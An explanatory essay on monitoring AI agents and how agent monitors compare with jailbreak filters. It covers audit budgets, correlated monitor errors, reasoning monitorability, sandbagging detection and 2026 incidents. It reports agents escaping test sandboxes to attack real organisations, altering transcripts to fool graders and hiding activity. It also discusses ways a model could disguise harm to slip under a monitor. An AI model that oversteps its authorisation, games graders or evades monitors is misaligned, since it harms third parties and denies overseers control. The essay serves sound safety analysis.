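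A recent experiment by Anthropic supports his worry. The company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was making the case for its automated monitor, and the testers were in the middle of a programming task, whereas an auditor's only job is to examine alarms. Still, the decline within a session suggests that a company should limit how many alarms each reviewer sees, or include some known harmful actions to check that reviewers are paying attention.

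### What 200 reviews can catch

Suppose the company can review 200 of its 1,008 daily alarms and chooses them at random. Each alarm then has about a 20% chance of review. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, the chance that a harmful action is both flagged and reviewed is 0.8 × 200/1,008, or about 16%.

Adding reviewers would help in direct proportion to their number. If a review takes ten minutes, about four people could do 200 in a day, and reviewing every alarm would take 21 people. That is a lot of staff for a small firm, but a company whose agents take a million actions a day could probably afford them.

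Auditing alarms in order of the monitor's scores, instead of at random, can achieve much of the same improvement without more staff, because the scores help identify which alarms are most likely to be real. How much this ranking helps depends on how the scores are distributed. The right-hand column of this table assumes that the scores for harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of the same width, spaced to match the monitor's two error rates.

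| Alarms reviewed per day | Chance of catching a harmful action, random choice | Same, most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 51% |
| 200 | 16% | 65% |
| 500 | 40% | 74% |
| All 1,008 | 80% | 80% |

Under this assumption, reviewing the 50 most suspicious alarms would catch more than reviewing 500 random ones. Choosing the top 200 alarms each day is equivalent to raising the threshold until the monitor produces only 200, so a company with a fixed audit budget can set the threshold to match it.

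The ranking may work much less well against a model that disguises its harmful actions. Many of the inputs that defeated detectors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues did not look harmful, and a monitored model might likewise take harmful actions that score just above the threshold. Reviewing the top 200 alarms would then catch none of them. Random selection would still catch 16%, because the model can't influence which alarms are selected.

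A company can get most of both benefits by splitting the budget. If it reviews the top 150 alarms and a random 50 of the others, it catches 63% of harmful actions when the ranking works as assumed, only two percentage points less than if it reviewed the top 200. If a model keeps all its alarms near the bottom of the ranking, the random reviews still catch about 5% of its harmful actions.

Repeated alarms are another way to rank cases. An alarm multiplies the odds that something is harmful by *t*/*f*, which is 800 in the example. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so one alarm raises them only to 1 to 125. A second independent alarm about the same piece of work multiplies them by 800 again, to about 6 to 1, or an 86% chance. In practice, a harmless but unusual job will often set off several alarms for the same reason, so a second alarm usually raises the odds by less than this. How long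 to wait for more evidence is an old problem in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times.

The company could also avoid the audit bottleneck by immediately blocking every flagged action, as Claude Code does. This would stop 80% of harmful actions, but it would also interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones a day and give the agent feedback with every block.

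These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they examine. If they recognised only half, every figure in the table would halve.

### One harmful action or ten

Let *d* be the chance that alarm and review together catch a given harmful action. If the outcomes are independent, the company misses all of *n* harmful actions with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so the chance that it catches at least one is

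1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

With random review, *d* is 16%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful actions is about 82%. That chance reaches 50% after four actions and 95% after 18. A weak audit can therefore be quite effective against a model that misbehaves regularly. If the model can do all the damage in a single action, the chance of catching it remains 16%.

The number of harmful actions a plan requires therefore matters a great deal, in misuse as well. Sharma and colleagues consider a user who needs detailed answers about every step of a long scientific process and has a 60% chance of getting each one. If there are ten steps and partial answers are no use, the chance of getting everything is 0.6%. They present this as an illustration and note that it treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because an attack that gets one answer will get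 most of the others too.

Harmful actions by a single model could be linked in the same way. An 80% detection rate may then mean that the monitor flags every action in four plans out of five and none in the fifth. The chance of catching a harmful action then depends on how the company chooses which alarms to review.

| Ten harmful actions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 82% |
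| Monitor flags all ten or none; reviewers draw single alarms | 71% |
| Monitor flags all ten or none; all ten are in one session, and reviewers draw whole sessions | 16% |
| Monitor certainly has a blind spot that covers all ten | 0% |

In the third row, the ten actions are all caught or missed together, so the chance of catching at least one is no higher than for a single action. Drawing alarms for review one at a time avoids most of this loss, because each of the ten gets its own chance of review. Reviewers can still read the rest of the session afterward if they need it to understand an alarm.

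Between these extremes, uneven detection always makes the formula too optimistic. Suppose *d* is 32% for half of all possible plans and zero for the other half. The average is still 16%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten actions falls from 82% to 49%. The extra detection on the easily detected plans adds little, because the company would probably have caught those anyway.

Detection is likely to be uneven. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for the US military in which intrusion detectors did much worse on attacks they had not seen before. Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that test, the monitor missed 81% of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The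 81% is uncertain because the site is a secondary source and language models did much of the judging. But a monitor's detection rate clearly depends on the actions it is tested on, and a misaligned model would not choose its actions to match the company's test set.

Universal jailbreaks show that a weakness in a safeguard often extends across many requests. A company should therefore not assume that its monitor's misses are independent, and should treat the 82% as closer to a best case than a forecast.

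### Combining several monitors

Adding a second monitor to cover the first one's blind spots can lower the chance of catching a harmful action when a company can review only some of its alarms. Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first, the two make their errors independently, and the company counts an alarm whenever either one flags an action. Together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of harmful actions, but they also raise nearly 2,000 false alarms a day. If the company reviews 200 randomly chosen alarms a day, its chance of catching a harmful action falls from 16% with one monitor to about 10% with two.

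If the company instead counts an alarm only when both monitors flag an action, the detection rate drops to 64%, but there is only about one false alarm a day. Reviewers can then examine every alarm, so the chance of catching a harmful action rises to 64%. When the audit budget is tight, it can therefore be better to use the second monitor to remove false alarms than to flag more harmful actions.

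Claude Code's monitor blocks a command only if both its quick filter and its slower check flag it. By Anthropic's figures, the slower check clears about 95% of the harmless commands that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

All of this arithmetic depends on independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques together fail only once in ten billion cases, on the assumption that their failures are independent. If the techniques all fail in the same cases, adding more of them gains nothing. For two monitors that each miss a share *m* of harmful actions, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the share that both miss is

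*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions (*m* = 20%) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 12%, three times as many as if their misses were independent. False alarms can be correlated too. If half of one monitor's false alarms were also flagged by the other, requiring both to flag an action would leave about 500 false alarms a day, and reviewing 200 alarms a day at random would catch only 25% of harmful actions instead of 64%.

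Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

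These studies cover exam questions and forecasts, so they can't show how correlated two monitors' misses would be. The effect also depends on how a company combines the monitors' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A company that investigated whenever any one of 15 monitors flagged an action might therefore miss very little, but it would have to investigate the false alarms of all 15.

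A shared mistake is most harmful when it is shared by the monitor and the agent. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. A monitor with the same misconception as an agent would likewise miss the agent's honest mistake. This is less of a problem if the agent does harm knowingly, because there is then no misconception for the monitor to share.

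The errors of two different kinds of detector may be more independent than those of two language models. Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines a language-model classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe uses almost no compute. The attacks were old, and nobody had adapted them to the combination. A company that runs its own agents can read their internal activity, so it could monitor them the same way.

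People are also a different kind of detector, but they added very little in Anthropic's experiment. The automated monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If their errors had been independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. Apparently, the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to recognise. Reviewers who have more time and can see the rest of the session might do better, but a company should measure this on the actions its monitor misses.

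### After a catch

A company that catches an agent misbehaving can withdraw every copy of it, whereas a banned chatbot user can come back with a new account and the same jailbreak, or pass the jailbreak on. Researchers can also put copies of the agent back into the same situation, change one detail at a time and see when it repeats the harmful action. They can search the stored transcripts for similar actions, including some that the monitor never flagged. In the running example, catching one action out of ten could lead the company to the other nine. This makes regular misbehaviour a bad strategy for a misaligned model. If the model took one harmful action a day and each had a 16% chance of being caught, the company would catch it after six days on average, and would have a more than 99% chance of catching it within a month. But an investigation can't bring back data that has already left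 the company, so catching the model helps less if its first harmful action is the decisive one.

Detection prevents harm only if an alarm leads to action. During the red-teaming described by Sharma and colleagues, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had in fact flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after each alarm. A monitor has more ways to fail after a correct alarm, because a person may have to read the alarm, understand it and persuade someone else to stop the agent, all before the harm is complete.

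The person must also work out why the agent did it, and the base-rate problem applies here too. Anthropic keeps an internal log of dangerous things its agents have done. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness. If 999 out of 1,000 confirmed harmful actions are mistakes, a reviewer who assumes each one is a mistake will nearly always be right but will miss the one deliberate act, so a model that meant harm could plausibly pass its action off as a mistake.

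The natural response to a mistake is to fix the monitor and put the agent back to work, and this does improve the monitor. After Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's monitor against Apollo Research's attacks, it was tested on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the agent's action was deliberate, however, a better monitor doesn't change the model's motive, and the model may have further chances to act on it. Withdrawing a valuable model after every accident would make no sense, so a company needs to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to justify taking the model out of service until researchers have established why it acted that way.

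## Recognising harmful actions instead of harmful text

A reviewer may have to decide whether an AI agent caused damage by mistake or on purpose, a question that a chat filter can mostly ignore. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the filter only has to recognise the instructions. But an agent that deletes a folder may be clearing out old files or destroying evidence, and the command is the same either way. Jailbreaks show how well developers can detect dangerous text, but detecting dangerous actions is easier in some ways and harder in others.

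### What each detector has to judge

Common chat guards classify messages using a fixed list of harms. According to *Safety Sentry* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an agent should stop and ask its user, these guards treat safety as a property of the text alone. This simplification is reasonable for weapons, because a developer can list most of what the chatbot must not explain.

Such a list would not be enough for an agent. Sending a customer database to an outside address is a leak, unless the user is changing suppliers and asked for the transfer. A monitor therefore has to compare the action with the task. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for agents, treats the user's request, the agent's actions and its tool results as relevant evidence, and the model lets users supply their own rules. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) adds that safety can depend on how requests, actions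 and results relate across a whole interaction.

A system that recognises harmful text well may not recognise harmful actions well, and vice versa. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), guards built to moderate content struggle with the risks of agents' tool use. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested four models as agents and found that, for three of them, the safety of their text poorly predicted the safety of their actions. A company with a strong chat filter therefore can't assume that the same technology would make a strong monitor. Likewise, finding a jailbreak that defeats the filter doesn't reveal any action that a monitor would miss.

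*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, suggests that judging actions is hard. Guard models label each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. They are scored by F1, which is high only if a guard finds most of the unsafe actions and is usually right when it calls an action unsafe. The most balanced guard scored 0.76 on unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from a prompt, was right 77% of the time when it called an action unsafe, but it found only 48% of the unsafe actions. In the hardest part of the benchmark, where ordinary tasks contain added risks, no guard had an average F1 above 0.48 across the three labels. The benchmark uses a fixed set of actions, so an attacker who adapted to a particular guard would presumably get more unsafe actions past it.

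### Evidence and time

A chat filter often has to classify an answer before it is complete. Anthropic's filters check an answer in batches while the model is still writing, and the opening may be harmless on its own but dangerous given what follows. To train their probe (a simple calculation on the model's internal activity), Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over a run of consecutive tokens, so that one stray high score can't flag an entire exchange. The filter also has to use little computation, because it runs on all traffic. The original Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23%.

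A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards can use the complete log, including the consequences of each action, and a company can spend extra computing power on suspicious cases. A monitor that blocks actions before they run loses part of this advantage because it must judge each action without knowing its result.

The log may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much a monitor gains from reading it. They gave monitors only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, counts 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In most of them, the score was

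detection rate × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that read only the actions and answer, and monitors that read everything generally did best. Monitors given only actions or short reasoning did so poorly that Guan and colleagues doubt whether developers could rely on this kind of monitoring for future systems unless monitors improve a lot.

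The score is useful for comparing sources of evidence, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would be practical. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones scores 0.80. One that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 10% of harmless ones scores slightly higher, at 0.81, but if harm is rare it would produce about 100 times as many alarms.

Delayed review also leaves time to question the model. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and found that giving their new reasoning to the monitor improved its score. The models' answers helped less than the reasoning behind them, which suggests that the models were less forthcoming when addressing the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but the method would suit a company examining a few suspicious transcripts more closely. A chat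 provider cannot inspect a jailbreaker's private reasoning this way.

The advantage lasts only as long as the reasoning stays informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the condition that whenever a model needs to reason to carry out a harmful action, the incriminating part must appear in the written reasoning in a form the monitor can read. If it doesn't, actions may be a poor substitute for it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their computation through the same layers several times. As the number of passes increased, some final answers became shorter and left out explanations that were still explicit in the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that relies on written reasoning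 therefore has to measure how useful that reasoning is for each new model.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Getting past a detector can leave an attacker with a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, which cut its science score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The loss is larger than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing would get 25% right. The model scored 49.2 points above guessing without a jailbreak, 24 points above with the first (about half its original advantage), and 7.3 points above with the second (about a seventh).

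The loss probably varies because these attacks give the model extra work, and some add more than others. An attacker who knows several ways past a filter can also choose the one with the smallest loss. AISI's universal jailbreaks reduced accuracy only slightly, and the best one from OpenAI's automated search barely affected Sol, so getting past a filter need not seriously impair the model.

A monitored model would face a different handicap if the monitor reads its reasoning, because it would have to plan the harm without writing the plan down. That could be a serious obstacle when the problem is too hard to solve without written steps. Guan and colleagues found that agents were generally easier to monitor when their reasoning was longer, which suggests that long, difficult plans would be the hardest to hide.

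Even a small handicap adds up over many steps. If a plan has ten independent steps and the model has a 95% chance of completing each one, it has about a 60% chance of completing them all. If hiding its reasoning lowers the chance per step to 85%, the overall chance falls to about 20%. A model that can notice and repeat a failed step would lose less. An agent can also do some kinds of harm with hardly any thought and no long plan, such as leaving a password in a public file.

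A company can also make evasion harder by spending more on computing or accepting a slightly less capable model. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The size of the tax in practice is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding.

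### Telling sabotage from honest error

A model can do harm by deliberately doing its work badly, even if it takes no forbidden action. Researchers call this sandbagging when it happens on a test, and it could lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs.

AISI has tried to detect sandbagging with monitors that read the model's outputs and written reasoning, and with deception probes, small classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well regardless of task difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy on a larger model instructed to sandbag in a complex task involving tools. AISI suggests that monitors sometimes mistake honest errors for sandbagging, so they raise more false alarms on hard tasks, where models make more of these errors. AISI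 also found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models that were only told to underperform.

Sandbagging is harder to detect on hard tasks because honest models often fail them too. Suppose an honest model fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a sandbagging model fails every time. One failure then multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 50 on an easy task but by only 2.5 on a hard one. A model that underperformed only slightly would be even harder to detect. If it failed 50% of hard tasks instead of 40%, testers would need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at a 5% false-positive rate. They would also need to know in advance that an honest version of the model would fail 40%.

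AISI also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that sandbagged without being told to. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. If the monitor recognised every case, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.11% on the rate of sandbagging. If it recognised only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. Nobody knows what share of cases the monitor recognises, and AISI acknowledges that models may be sandbagging in ways its monitors can't detect. The search is therefore much more reassuring about models that write down their intention to underperform than about models that conceal it.

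Intent does not always matter, however. A company can stop an agent from deleting a live database without knowing why the agent tried. Chat filters face ambiguous cases too, because the same knowledge of software vulnerabilities can help an attacker or a defender, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. Monitors are at a particular disadvantage when the harm is poor work, such as a code review that overlooks a serious flaw.

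An agent's behaviour after a warning may help reviewers judge its intent. In *RAIL Guard*, agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe action. If agents that make honest mistakes usually behave like this, an agent that keeps trying to reach the same harmful result deserves suspicion. But 31 cases is a small sample, and overeager agents can be persistent too. One at Anthropic tried to publish a report after failing to upload it.

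### Too few known cases

Developers can produce harmful text for testing on demand and grade it against a list of criteria. Examples of a model deliberately harming its own developer are much harder to obtain, because developers have to construct them or adapt other material. *AdaGuard*, for instance, was trained on 10,939 examples, which its developers made by relabelling existing records of agents and adding versions with changed rules or behaviour.

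Guan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by designing tests in which they can work out what the model did. In some tests, they change a single detail, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the model's answers change. If they do, the monitor has to recognise that the hint influenced the model. Other tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, so a correct answer shows that the model used one of them. They also set impossible coding tasks, where a model that passes the automated checks must have cheated. These tests provide fairly reliable labels, but most of them involve hints, bias, flattery or ordinary problem-solving. A monitor's performance on them may not predict how well it would detect sabotage by a model trying to avoid detection.

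Without reliable labels, even a drop in flags is hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better, that the monitor misses more, or both. Better behaviour is a plausible explanation because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra.

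The public is also less likely to learn of an evaded monitor than of a jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has the forbidden answer as proof and may be able to claim a bounty. A model that evades its monitor has no reason to report it, and the company may never find out. The lack of a long public record of evaded monitors is therefore weak evidence that monitors work.

### A monitor weaker than the model it reads

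If a company chooses an older model as its monitor because it trusts that model more, the agent may be more capable than the monitor. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on how much this gap could matter in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Each attacker used up to four automated methods and could make up to 25 attempts per request. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

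Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted this equation to the results for each target:

logit(success rate) = *k* × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + *b*,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant *k* determines how strongly the gap affects success, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median trend across targets, leaving out a few early models that fitted poorly, had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. These values give the following predictions.

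| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Panfilov and colleagues extend the trend to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass human ability. If a strong model tried to get past a weak monitor, the attacker would instead have the advantage. So if people stopped finding jailbreaks because chatbots had become more capable than their attackers, that would be little reason to trust a monitor that is less capable than the model it monitors.

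But the percentages in the table don't apply directly to monitors. The attackers were trying to get chat models to answer them, and they received feedback after each attempt. Exam scores are also only a rough measure of how well a model can defend itself. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. AISI's competition data also showed almost no link between capability and robustness. A weak monitor with good training might therefore do better than the equation predicts.

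More evidence and computing power can also partly make up for a monitor's weakness. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor detected more about a strong agent when the monitor had more computing power to reason with, and that added computing power helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. More capable models were still generally better monitors.

### How the comparison depends on the harm

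Jailbreaks probably overstate the risk that an agent will evade a monitor when the harm is conspicuous. Suppose an agent tries to copy its company's most valuable model to an outside server. The transfer would be large and unrelated to the agent's task, and the company can forbid it in advance whatever the motive. The agent might also need several steps to arrange the transfer, and the log would record them all. A monitor that can read the log has much better evidence than a chat filter judging an unfinished answer.

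The comparison is less favourable if the company asks the agent to test a new model for dangerous abilities and the agent deliberately does the job badly. Its report would look like ordinary, imperfect work. The company wouldn't know the right result, and a weaker monitor might not be able to work it out. The effort needed to jailbreak a well-defended chatbot could then lead us to overestimate how hard it is to evade the monitor, because a chat filter has a definite kind of text to find.

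Many harms fall between these examples, such as a small flaw that an agent deliberately adds to a large program. The flaw may look like a mistake, but the agent may have had to reason about where to put it. If the monitor can read that reasoning, it has evidence of intent that a chat filter never gets from a jailbreaker. Otherwise, the monitor has to find the flaw in the code and judge whether it was deliberate, which a monitor weaker than the agent may be unable to do.

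## How monitoring performed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several organisations had to explain how AI agents had attacked real computer systems without authorisation. Their reports describe what the monitoring in place did and failed to do, though whether a monitor could find a deliberately planted flaw is mostly a question for experiments.

The three best-documented cases began as cybersecurity tests, in which an organisation sets a model a hacking task to find out what it can do. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. AISI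 deliberately allowed internet access, and one of its agents used it to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

Monitoring can fail in four ways. There may be no monitor, people may not act on an alarm, they may review the evidence too late, or the agent may get past a working monitor. Only the last resembles a jailbreak.

| Case | Monitoring of the runs | How the organisation found out | Time until it stopped the runs |
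|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | General security tools only | Staff sighting in late May; alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 | Nearly eight weeks after the first sighting; 5½ hours after the last alert |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | None in real time | Review of old transcripts from July 23 | About three months after the earliest case |
| AISI's test runs | General security tools only | Alert on July 28 | Three days after the activity began; about an hour after the alert |
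| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Runs without a monitor

OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models there also ran without the company's usual classifiers and monitoring. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

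All three organisations had removed safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. This is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks the model, but a weak reason to go without a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff, because such a monitor would not lower the model's score. AISI adds that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

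OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI deployed this system after the incident, and during its investigation it had tuned its monitors to the behaviour it already knew about, so the claim is weak evidence about what the monitors of early July would have caught. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also replayed some of the runs to the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A replay can't show what the agents would have tried next if something had blocked them.

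Still, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would probably have detected the attacks easily. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. In all four runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

### Alarms that did not stop the agents

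OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. They may have expected a hacking test to produce traffic that looked like hacking, though OpenAI does not give this as the reason.

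Another alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had identified and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents were on the internet again. The people who led the July 5 response had not understood the importance of the message board that another team had seen in May.

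Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and says in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

In the earlier calculation of an attacker's chance of success, noticing a failure helped only if somebody then stopped the attempts. On June 27, people noticed but let the agents continue, so the alarm did not help. A company that measures only its monitor's detection rate would overestimate its protection.

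The response to the July 19 alert was better but still slow compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. AISI began reviewing its agent's activity within minutes of its alert on July 28 and had stopped every run within about an hour. However, AISI had far less to stop, since its whole exercise had 122 runs, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

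Withdrawing the models also took days, and a company can withdraw every copy of a model only if it knows where the copies are. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. It reported that all workloads using the responsible family of research models were shut down by July 23, and it stopped training and running the main model on July 25. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

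### Evidence that people read too late

Anthropic had evidence of its incidents for about three months before anyone recognised it, because no one had looked. The earliest cases date from April, and Anthropic began searching for them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The search covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

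The incidents involved only six runs, so a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic says that real-time log monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would more thorough review by the company or its testing partner. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so it could not rely on victims to raise the alarm.

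Hugging Face noticed the attack and publicly disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI made the connection only after the July 19 alert led responders to stolen credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI's monitoring therefore helped identify who was behind the attack, but a week after it had ended and with help from Hugging Face.

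AISI's delay was shorter. Its agents' unauthorised activity ran from July 25 to 28, and general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. Until then, the main protection was someone outside AISI, a maintainer of the software project, who refused the malicious code even though the agent had created fake identities to press for its approval.

### Did any agent evade a working monitor?

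No monitor was reading the agents' runs in these incidents, so the absence of any reported case of an agent getting past one is very weak evidence of how robust a monitor would have been.

The closest evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack, using the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored them. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR found successful alterations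 in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. It also found little evidence that the agents had tried to mislead human reviewers. METR did not check these claims, and its own data were incomplete. Agents could have altered transcripts without affecting the monitoring logs if the two are separate records, but the published accounts don't establish how much a monitor would have missed. They do show that agents may try to change a record when they expect it to be read. A company should therefore keep the logs its monitors use out of its agents' reach.

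The message board also weakens the assumption that a monitored model would have few chances to learn from failure. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. Copies of a model that can communicate can share what they learn from each failure, so a company has to count their attempts together. But OpenAI also quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

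AISI's agent tried to hide what it had done from an outsider who had publicly challenged its code. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. There is no indication that it was trying to avoid AISI's monitoring, and a step it took to get around an outside website's restrictions set off AISI's alert.

The Medicare case can't be classified. Help Net Security reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. His confirmation doesn't establish whether a monitor was running, whether it raised an alarm or who responded.

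### How often models attempt such acts

AISI's later simulated test of GPT-6 Astra gives a better idea of how common this behaviour is than a handful of incidents can. Astra completed supply-chain attacks at a rate of 29.2%. Help Net Security also reports a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and no completed attacks by GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the results measure how often the models act this way, not how often a monitor would catch them.

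Unclear instructions explain some of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. OpenAI notes that in the July tests, AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks but had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In the September simulation, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets even when AISI's instructions explicitly limited the test to a list of local systems.

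The July runs can be roughly compared with the simulation. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with Sol (3%) included an unauthorised action against real people or organisations. These figures count any such action, whereas the simulation counts only completed attacks, and in some of the July runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. One case in 35 is also too few to show that Sol behaves differently outside a simulation. But both sets of results suggest that, with safeguards off, some current models take unauthorised actions often enough for a company to plan for them.

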